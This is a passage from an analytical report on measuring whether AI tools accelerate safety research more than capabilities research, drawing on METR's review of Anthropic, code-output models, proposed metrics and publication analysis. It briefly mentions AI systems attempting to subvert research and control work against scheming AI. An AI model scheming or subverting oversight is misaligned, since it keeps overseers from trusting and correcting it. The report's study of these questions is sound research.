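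The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in August, with Anthropic's regular report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

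The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A company has a reason to round down near a threshold and to round up when it reports how much AI helps its safety teams.

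Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. He also promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

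*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus, filed on 10 November, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. As he describes them, neither statement deals with safety research separately.

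thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the study and wants Congress to subpoena the full report. McCandlish's argument has real force for a recipe, such as which kinds of experiment agents now run on their own. It is much weaker for a ratio. If METR published only that safety teams reported, say, 0.8 times the gain of pre-training teams, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a better model. So the confidentiality that hides the evidence about acceleration needn't hide the comparison between fields, provided someone with access thinks to ask for it.

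### From lines of code to uplift

According to one public internal record, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude's code was still somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

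Kwa estimates what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that they divide their time optimally, and that AI speeds up only coding. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard model in economics, research uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding, or 8^0.5 = 2.83.

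The simplest form has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so Kwa tried other values. When researchers can hardly substitute coding for other work, they respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Total code can then rise eightfold only if coding becomes about 23 times faster, which frees enough time for other work to give an uplift of 2.75. When they can substitute easily, they spend more time coding, so a speed-up of about 4.8 explains the same rise and the uplift is 2.91. The two uplifts are nearly equal because the method is least sensitive to this assumption when code output rises about 7.4 times. For a team whose code had only tripled, the same two cases would give uplifts ranging from 1.59 to 1.88.

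Kwa's other corrections lower the figure. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and correcting for this gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. AI code may also be longer for the same function. In METR's first developer trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks with AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Applying the 1.8 ratio to Anthropic lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the extra code may be barely useful, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

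Others at METR disagree with his conclusions as well as his modelling. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress can be consistent with his estimate, because he estimates the gain per researcher and Anthropic estimated the pace of research as a whole. In the formula that includes computing power, an uplift of 2.83 corresponds to a pace of about 1.77.

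The method would work for both fields if a company published code output by team, but the result would depend heavily on how much each field codes. Suppose safety researchers spent 40 percent of their time coding before AI and capabilities researchers spent 60 percent (both shares are invented). An eightfold rise in code in both fields then gives uplifts of 2.30 and 3.48, so the differential effect is 0.66. Kwa's assumption that other work gets no faster also sets the benefit of literature tools to zero. If AI made all other work 1.3 times faster in both fields, the differential effect would rise to 0.70, because safety researchers spend more of their time on that work.

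### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models made the ratings. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

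The share of work led by AI is different from uplift. Suppose Claude led 26 percent of the work, measured by the hours it used to take people, and that work now took none of their time. With a fixed mix of work, that alone would give an uplift of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. A researcher who directs every step herself but works twice as fast with Claude's help might add nothing to the index. METR's interviews suggest that this second kind of gain is currently larger.

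Anthropic's headline figures cover all its AI research and development, and there seems to be no public breakdown between safety and capabilities. A breakdown would show which field's work is easier to hand over to AI, which is where the forecasts about feedback and fuzzy tasks differ. Neither the index nor the count of code measures reading. If Claude finds and summarises 40 papers and a person then chooses the experiment, the project could easily count as human-led, with the usual amount of code.

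### Fourteen metrics and who would see them

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most developed plan for collecting better records. Three of its 14 metrics directly compare safety with capabilities research. Two others, time tracking and headcount, would supply figures that such a comparison needs.

| Metric | Use for comparing the fields | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
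| Tests of AI on research tasks (#1) | Scores on safety tasks against scores on capabilities tasks | High | Low |
| Trials of people, AI, and people with AI (#2) | The same, including human researchers | Moderate, since skilled participants are expensive | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys (#6) | Reported gains by team, such as safety and pre-training | High | Low |
| Automated time tracking (#8) | Time spent on literature and on checking AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
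| Headcount and performance by team (#11) | Size of each field inside a company | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The staff survey is the most useful of these for literature tools. Chan and colleagues suggest asking about literature review separately from coding, experiments and writing, and comparing teams. A company that did both would have literature gains by team, which is very nearly the quantity in question. If safety staff saved four hours in a 40-hour week on literature and pre-training staff saved one, the speed uplifts would be 1.10 and 1.025, and the differential effect 1.07. Chan and colleagues warn that people stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job, so a researcher who has handed all her searching to an agent might leave the literature review line blank.

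Time tracking would not rely on researchers' memories, and software could do it by classifying what is on their screens. But the suggested categories would mislead anyone studying literature tools, because reading papers, writing prompts and reviewing AI output are all counted separately. In the earlier example of a review that takes two hours with the tool instead of six, the tracker could count those two hours as prompting and reviewing output, and show literature time falling to zero. The plan also calls for averages across all researchers, so a company would have to add a breakdown by team.

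Chan and colleagues expect some metrics to be too sensitive to publish, and suggest that companies share those only with outside auditors or key government officials. They also recommend confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They suggest this for the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The three metrics that compare safety with capabilities aren't on this list. Companies would collect those themselves and could choose to publish the results, since they are less sensitive.

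That leaves room for selective reporting, which the proposal anticipates for weak benchmark results. METR's study gives some idea of what companies would disclose. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, but let METR publish the result of the Slack polls. This fits Chan and colleagues' view that staff surveys have low sensitivity because subjective answers tell competitors little. However, the survey results by team remained unpublished. Since an outside evaluator has already seen them, publishing a ratio would require no new data, only Anthropic's consent and a decision about which teams to count as safety.

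## Publication and citation analysis

Companies can keep their internal records private, but safety and capabilities researchers both publish papers, and each paper has a date, authors and references. An analyst could use these to check whether safety researchers' output or reading changed more than capabilities researchers' after a tool came out. Nobody seems to have done this, but several large studies have looked for AI's effect on science as a whole, and others have sorted AI papers by field.

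### From a pile of papers to a comparison

Suppose a company launches a deep-research agent in January. The analyst collects AI papers from the two years before and the two years after, and a language model labels each one as safety or capabilities research. She then has to work out which authors use AI tools. She can look for signs of AI writing in their abstracts, or she can ignore individual use and treat everyone as having access from January. Finally, she compares how three things changed in each field:

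- output, measured as papers per author per year;
- references, including how many topics they cover and how old the cited work is;
- the delay between a paper's appearance and its first citation.

Reference lists and citation delay are the measures closest to what a research-synthesis tool does. If the tool finds papers that authors used to miss, their reference lists should be broader, and if it finds new work sooner, the delay should shrink. Output can rise for reasons unrelated to reading, such as faster coding.

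### Sorting papers by field

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva was studying whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract names them. A first pass over titles and abstracts labelled 3,172 papers as safety, keeping doubtful cases. A second pass with longer instructions judged how central safety was to each paper and confirmed 2,182, so stopping after the first pass would have given a count 45 percent higher.

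Silva also had a different model repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a central concern of a paper. But because 77 percent of the papers meet this criterion, the models would often agree by chance. Where they disagreed, a human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

The definition of safety research matters as much as the model. Silva counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put general reliability work in another category. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review, used a much broader definition and found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error without doing damage. These papers often use the word "control", so a keyword search for it would mix work on steering an agent with research on AI control.

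*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) offers a way to handle borderline papers. It checks each paper for keywords from a list of safety terms and a list of ethics terms, then scores the paper by the share of matches that are safety terms. Of 6,442 papers, 609 matched both lists and count as mixed. An analyst could score papers between safety and capabilities the same way, then check whether leaving out the mixed papers changes the result.

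Safety papers are rare, so small sorting errors distort their numbers, as they do in usage logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 50,000 papers are about safety, and that the model finds all of them but also mislabels 1 percent of the others as safety papers. Those 490 mislabelled papers make up a third of the labelled safety set. If true safety output then grows by 15 percent and the rest by 3 percent, the labelled set grows by only 11 percent. A second pass that removed four-fifths of the false positives and lost 5 percent of the real safety papers would raise the measured growth to 13.9 percent.

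An error rate that changes over time is worse. Suppose neither field grows, but "alignment" becomes a fashionable word and the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent. The labelled set would grow from 1,490 to 1,735 papers, or 16 percent. To catch this, people would have to check a sample of labels from every year, rather than one sample at the start.

Labels can also reflect who wrote a paper instead of what it contains. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how people often treat research from safety teams or well-known safety researchers as relevant to safety by default. Hiding names and employers from the labelling model prevents this. It does not solve the related problem that scores on some safety tests rise whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* recommends reporting how closely scores on every new safety test track capabilities. An analyst could use those correlations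 to move some papers into the mixed group.

### Comparing changes around a launch

Let Y be the average number of papers per author per year, with S for safety, C for capabilities, 0 for before the launch and 1 for after it. The difference-in-differences estimate is

D = (ln Y_S1 − ln Y_S0) − (ln Y_C1 − ln Y_C0)

and e^D is growth in safety divided by growth in capabilities. If safety authors go from 2.0 papers a year to 2.4 and capabilities authors from 3.0 to 3.3, the result is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. Anything that raises output by the same proportion in both fields cancels out, such as a new conference that accepts a lot of papers from everyone.

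The result is the differential effect on published output only if the two fields would have grown by the same proportion without the tool, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Safety research has violated this assumption for years. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research since 2015, long before chatbots. Silva's counts, which were used to calculate the growth figures in the table, show how ignoring this misleads an analyst.

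| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| All other papers | 10,576 | 13,933 | 18,878 |
| Safety growth on the year before | | 3.63 | 2.21 |
| Other growth on the year before | | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Safety growth divided by other growth | | 2.75 | 1.63 |

If a tool had launched at the end of 2024, an analyst who simply compared total papers would conclude that it had raised safety output by 63 percent relative to everything else. One who instead expected safety's relative growth in 2024 to continue would conclude that the tool had cut safety's relative output by 41 percent. Neither conclusion is believable, and most of the change in relative output probably comes from people entering the field.

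To exclude newcomers, the analyst would keep only people who had published in one of the fields before the launch, and measure their papers per year. She should also calculate D for several years before the launch. If it is far from zero, the trends weren't parallel. A stronger design uses differences in access within each field. If some universities bought a subscription and others didn't, she could compare subscribers' growth with non-subscribers' growth in safety, do the same in capabilities, and divide the first result by the second. A boom in safety research would then cancel out as long as it affected both kinds of university equally.

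Following the same authors also shrinks the sample. If a panel had 1,000 safety authors who each wrote two papers a year, and the counts varied only by chance, the ratio would have to be about 1.09 for the analyst to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The earlier calculation based on the British literature review gave a differential effect of 1.04, which would take about 5,100 safety authors to detect. Real authors vary more from year to year than these estimates assume, so the panel would need to be larger still.

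### AI writing and the number of papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how AI affects research output. The study covers 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted authors as adopters from their first flagged abstract and compared them with similar authors who hadn't adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, by 52.9 percent in biology and by 59.8 percent in the social sciences.

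Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper produces an apparent rise in output even when AI has no effect. An author who posts three papers in March gives the detector three chances to flag one, so her apparent adoption tends to fall in a month when she posts more than usual. The month before can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual, and her ordinary output afterwards looks like an increase by comparison.

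In a simulation of 100,000 authors whose output never changed, the standard test still found a rise in output in 99.8 percent of cases. A rerun of the analysis on real arXiv data replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 using a copy of the detector.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the problem but argued that it explains only part of the gain. They re-estimated the gain in ways that avoid the quiet month or account for it.

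| Comparison | Estimated gain in output |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Gain beyond what random flags at the same rate produce | 13–20% |
| Early 2024 against early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17–25% |
| Flagged authors against those not flagged by that month | 7%, as a lower bound |

The comparison of early 2024 with early 2022 has no control group, so the increase may partly reflect general growth in submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that any of these gains is causal, because people choose whether and when to adopt. Renault and colleagues don't rule out an effect of AI. A modest gain, well below 36 percent, seems more likely than none.

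The dispute matters more for comparing fields than for studying science as a whole. In the simplest case Renault and colleagues work through, the false gain multiplies apparent output by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of papers the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 30 percent of papers in safety and 10 percent in capabilities (invented numbers), and AI helps nobody. Safety authors would appear to gain 43 percent and capabilities authors 11 percent, so the multiplier for safety would be 1.29 times the one for capabilities. An analyst could mistake this for a large advantage to safety, when the only difference is that safety authors polish their abstracts with AI more often. Dating adoption in one year and measuring output in another avoids the problem, as does using the tool's launch date as everyone's adoption date.

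Language is another source of false differences. On arXiv, Kusumegi and colleagues originally estimated that output rose 43 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7 percent for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, probably because writing in English is harder for the first group. Taking those figures at face value, suppose 60 percent of capabilities authors and 25 percent of safety authors belong to the group that gains 43 percent, and everyone else gains 23.7 percent. Output would then rise about 28.5 percent in safety and 35.3 percent in capabilities, a ratio of 1.285 to 1.353, or 0.95, even if AI helped everyone read equally.

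We can't assume these results apply to AI researchers, either. Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI subfields out of their output analysis to avoid confusing the effect of AI tools with the boom in AI research. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) included them in a study of 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. The number of computer-science papers was already climbing and rose faster after 2022, an acceleration the study associates with language models. But the study didn't separate users of these models from non-users, and money and people were pouring into AI in the same years.

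### What authors read and cite

Part of the study by Kusumegi and colleagues bears much more directly on literature tools and doesn't depend on detecting AI writing. It uses records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, including which search engine had sent each reader. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the change from before to after the launch among readers who came from Bing with the change among those who came from Google.

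After the launch of Bing's chatbot, Bing's readers opened books at a 26 percent higher rate relative to Google's. The median paper they opened was 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations. This counts against the fear that AI search would send everyone to the same famous papers. The main doubt is that the chatbot attracted people curious about AI, who may already have had different reading habits. The comparison is therefore most convincing if it follows the same people from before the launch to after it.

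Someone with access to these records could run the analysis separately for safety and capabilities documents. If Bing's safety readers shifted towards newer and less-cited papers more than its capabilities readers did, that would be evidence that AI search changes reading more in safety. This comparison wouldn't show whether the reading led to better research, and arXiv's records don't include forum posts.

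Reference lists changed in the same direction. Authors whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing cited books 11.9 percent more often, and the works they cited were 0.379 years newer on average. These estimates also date adoption from the first flagged abstract. Renault and colleagues' criticism concerns paper counts, so it's unclear how much it affects these results.

Comparing the age of references between fields has a more basic problem. In a field whose literature grows fast, most papers are recent, so references are young whatever tools people use. If the number of papers has always doubled every year, the average paper is 1.44 years old. If it has always grown 2.5-fold every year, the average is 1.09 years. That difference of 0.35 years is almost as large as the effect Kusumegi and colleagues found, and it requires no change in how people search. Their comparison of users with non-users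 mostly avoids this problem, but a comparison of safety with capabilities research would not.

The analyst can divide the average age of an author's references by the average age of the papers the author could have cited. To measure the delay before a first citation, the analyst can calculate the share of new papers cited within six months. This fixed window treats old and recent papers alike, whereas the average delay among papers already cited would look too short for recent ones, because the slow cases haven't been cited yet. In a growing field, more papers could cite each new one, so the share needs to be adjusted for that number.

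The number of references is less informative. Bekkerman and colleagues found that it levelled off in computer science and physics but grew faster in medicine and biology. They suggest that computer scientists used AI for literature reviews before chatbots and that medical researchers are now catching up. The counts alone can't test this. If it is right, these tools may have already affected reference counts in AI research before any launch date the analyst would choose.

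### Does AI narrow what people study?

A tool could speed up both fields and still push their researchers towards the same few topics. This would probably hurt safety research more, because some of its most important problems have few papers. Silva found only 28 papers in six years across the combined topics of control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

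Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers use AI. Against expert labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 means no missed papers or false positives. It found 310,957 such papers, under 1 percent of the total.

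Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then calculated how wide an area a random batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than other batches. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that they cluster around popular results without building on one another.

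The threefold difference isn't a measure of uplift, because busy, well-funded researchers may be more likely to take up AI, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. In their study, "using AI" mostly means analysing data with methods such as neural networks, rather than using chatbots to read papers. They left out computer science and mathematics, and their method misses AI use that authors don't mention. The study therefore provides very little evidence about literature tools, but its measure of breadth would work for safety and capabilities papers if the batches were the same size.

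Results from computer science show how that measure can mislead. Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers there have been growing more alike since well before 2022, as the field gathered around deep learning, and that the trend slowed slightly after 2021. Anyone who compared papers only from 2022 onward would have mistakenly attributed the trend to chatbots. In medicine and biology, most of the large apparent rise in similarity after 2022 came from standard text about licences and author roles, and the rise largely disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases. If AI conferences introduced a standard safety statement, capabilities papers could appear to move towards safety in the same way.

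### Weak points and remedies

The most serious weakness is using signs of AI writing as evidence that researchers use AI to read the literature. A researcher may use a deep-research agent to find sources but write every word herself, or use a chatbot only to correct her English. Suppose a literature tool raises output by 10 percent, and that 70 percent of authors with signs of AI writing use it, compared with 50 percent of other authors. The tool then accounts for a difference in output of only about 2 percent between the two groups. If AI writing itself raises output by 20 percent, nearly all of the measured gain comes from writing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) similarly warns that publication records don't show some uses of AI clearly enough to measure them.

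Detectors also go out of date. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", a well-known sign of AI writing, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. A detector relying on such words would wrongly show AI use falling just as better tools arrived. Retraining it on each year's models would help, but it would be better to ask authors which literature tools they use and, with their permission, link the answers to their publication records.

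Unpublished company work can reverse the result. Suppose 40 percent of capabilities research happens inside companies that publish none of it, and that a tool raises output by 20 percent there and by 5 percent elsewhere. Capabilities output then grows by 11 percent, but the number of published papers grows by only 5 percent. If safety output grows by 8 percent and all of it is published, the paper counts give a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1.03 (1.08/1.05), while the true ratio is 0.97 (1.08/1.11). Companies could supply counts of internal reports, or the analyst could limit her conclusion to open research. She should also check whether companies started to publish less around the launch, since a drop in publishing would look like a slowdown in capabilities research.

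Forum posts are easier to add because they are public and dated. Counting only conference papers misses much of the safety literature, and would make a safety researcher who switches from papers to forum posts seem less productive. But the same result may appear first as a post and then as a paper, so the analyst has to match them to avoid counting it twice. AI also makes posts quick to write, so a rise in their number may not reflect more research.

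Growth in safety funding raises output even among established authors, because grants pay for engineers and computing power. To separate this effect from a tool's, the analyst could compare authors in both fields who won grants at about the same time. The analyst could also look for a sudden change in output after the tool's launch, since funding tends to build up over several years. But researchers may take months to adopt a tool and longer to finish a paper with it, so its effect could be just as gradual.

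Finally, more papers may not mean more progress. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Polished text can hide a weak contribution, and safety papers may be harder to judge on substance because their claims are harder to test. A panel of experts could score a random sample of papers from each field without seeing the authors or dates. If the average score fell after the launch in one field, its extra papers would contribute less than the count suggests.

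### How much safety research needs capable models

A study posted on a web forum in September 2026 sorted safety papers by how much they depend on powerful AI. It is relevant to the earlier argument that safety research advances mostly when frontier AI does.

The study covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the rest.

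| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no AI model, as with a mathematical proof | 12% |
| 2 | Smaller or older models are enough | 52% |
| 3 | More capable models strengthen a result that also holds without them | 33% |
| 4 | The result needs the most capable models of its time | 3% |

Scores differed widely by subfield. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 percent of the interpretability papers, while most papers on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Control and monitoring had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9 percent, which makes sense because a safeguard against a scheming AI is hard to test on a model too weak to scheme. Among the most-cited quarter of papers, 7.3 percent scored 4 and the median score was 3 rather than 2.

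The scores are rough. The study's author labelled ten papers by hand and matched the model on five. Every disagreement was by one level, and none involved a 4. The model gave the higher score in four of the five disagreements, so the share of 3s is probably too high. With both stricter and looser instructions, the model scored no more than 5 percent of a sample of 100 papers as 4. The study doesn't cover unpublished company work, which is likely to include the research that most needs the newest models.

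A paper with a score of 2 may still depend on capabilities research. One of these papers tested a defence against unforeseen attacks on Llama 2 and two older models. Capabilities researchers had to build all three first, and if they had done so sooner, the safety paper could have appeared sooner. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that safety researchers must wait for each new frontier model, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from capabilities research in the long run.

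### Citations between the fields

Citations could give a rough measure of that longer-run gain and of the spillover in the other direction. People who model the two fields currently have to guess. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, assumes a spillover of strength 0.2 from safety to capabilities in the scenarios that include one.

One measure is the share of each field's references that go to the other, adjusted for the sizes of the fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of AI papers are about safety, 60 percent of safety papers' references go to capabilities papers, and 1 percent of capabilities papers' references go to safety papers. If everyone cited papers at random, those shares would be 98 and 2 percent. Safety papers therefore cite capabilities papers at 0.61 times the random rate, and capabilities papers cite safety papers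 at 0.5 times, so both fields cite each other less than chance would predict, and to a similar degree. The unadjusted shares would wrongly suggest that safety depends heavily on capabilities while capabilities researchers ignore safety.

A few papers may account for most of the links between safety and capabilities research. *Mind the Gap!* measured the links between safety and ethics research through joint authorship rather than citations, and found that 83 percent of links stay within one community and that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the links between the two. If safety and capabilities are connected in the same way, an average would be of little use, and the analyst should look closely at the few papers that both fields cite.

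The uplift calculation needs the share of each field's work that also advances the other. A language model could use the sentence around each citation to classify whether the citing paper builds on the cited work or only mentions it. Suppose that within two years of publication, capabilities authors build on 20 percent of safety papers and safety authors build on 2 percent of capabilities papers. With the earlier example's field sizes, these shares lower the differential effect from 1.115 to about 1.06, and nearly all of the drop comes from safety authors building on capabilities papers.

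Counting each cited paper once gives a paper that supplied one small trick the same weight as one that introduced a model used in hundreds of safety experiments, so the analyst would have to weight papers by how much others rely on them. Citations also miss influence that authors don't record, such as when safety researchers use a downloaded model without citing the paper that introduced its training method.

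Research-synthesis tools make citations between safety and capabilities papers harder to use as a measure over time. If an agent adds three safety papers to the background section of a capabilities paper, citations between the fields rise, although the authors may never have read the three papers. Counting only citations to work that the authors built on would remove most such citations. Comparing that count with the total before and after a tool's launch would also show whether the tool was spreading ideas between the fields or only lengthening reference lists.
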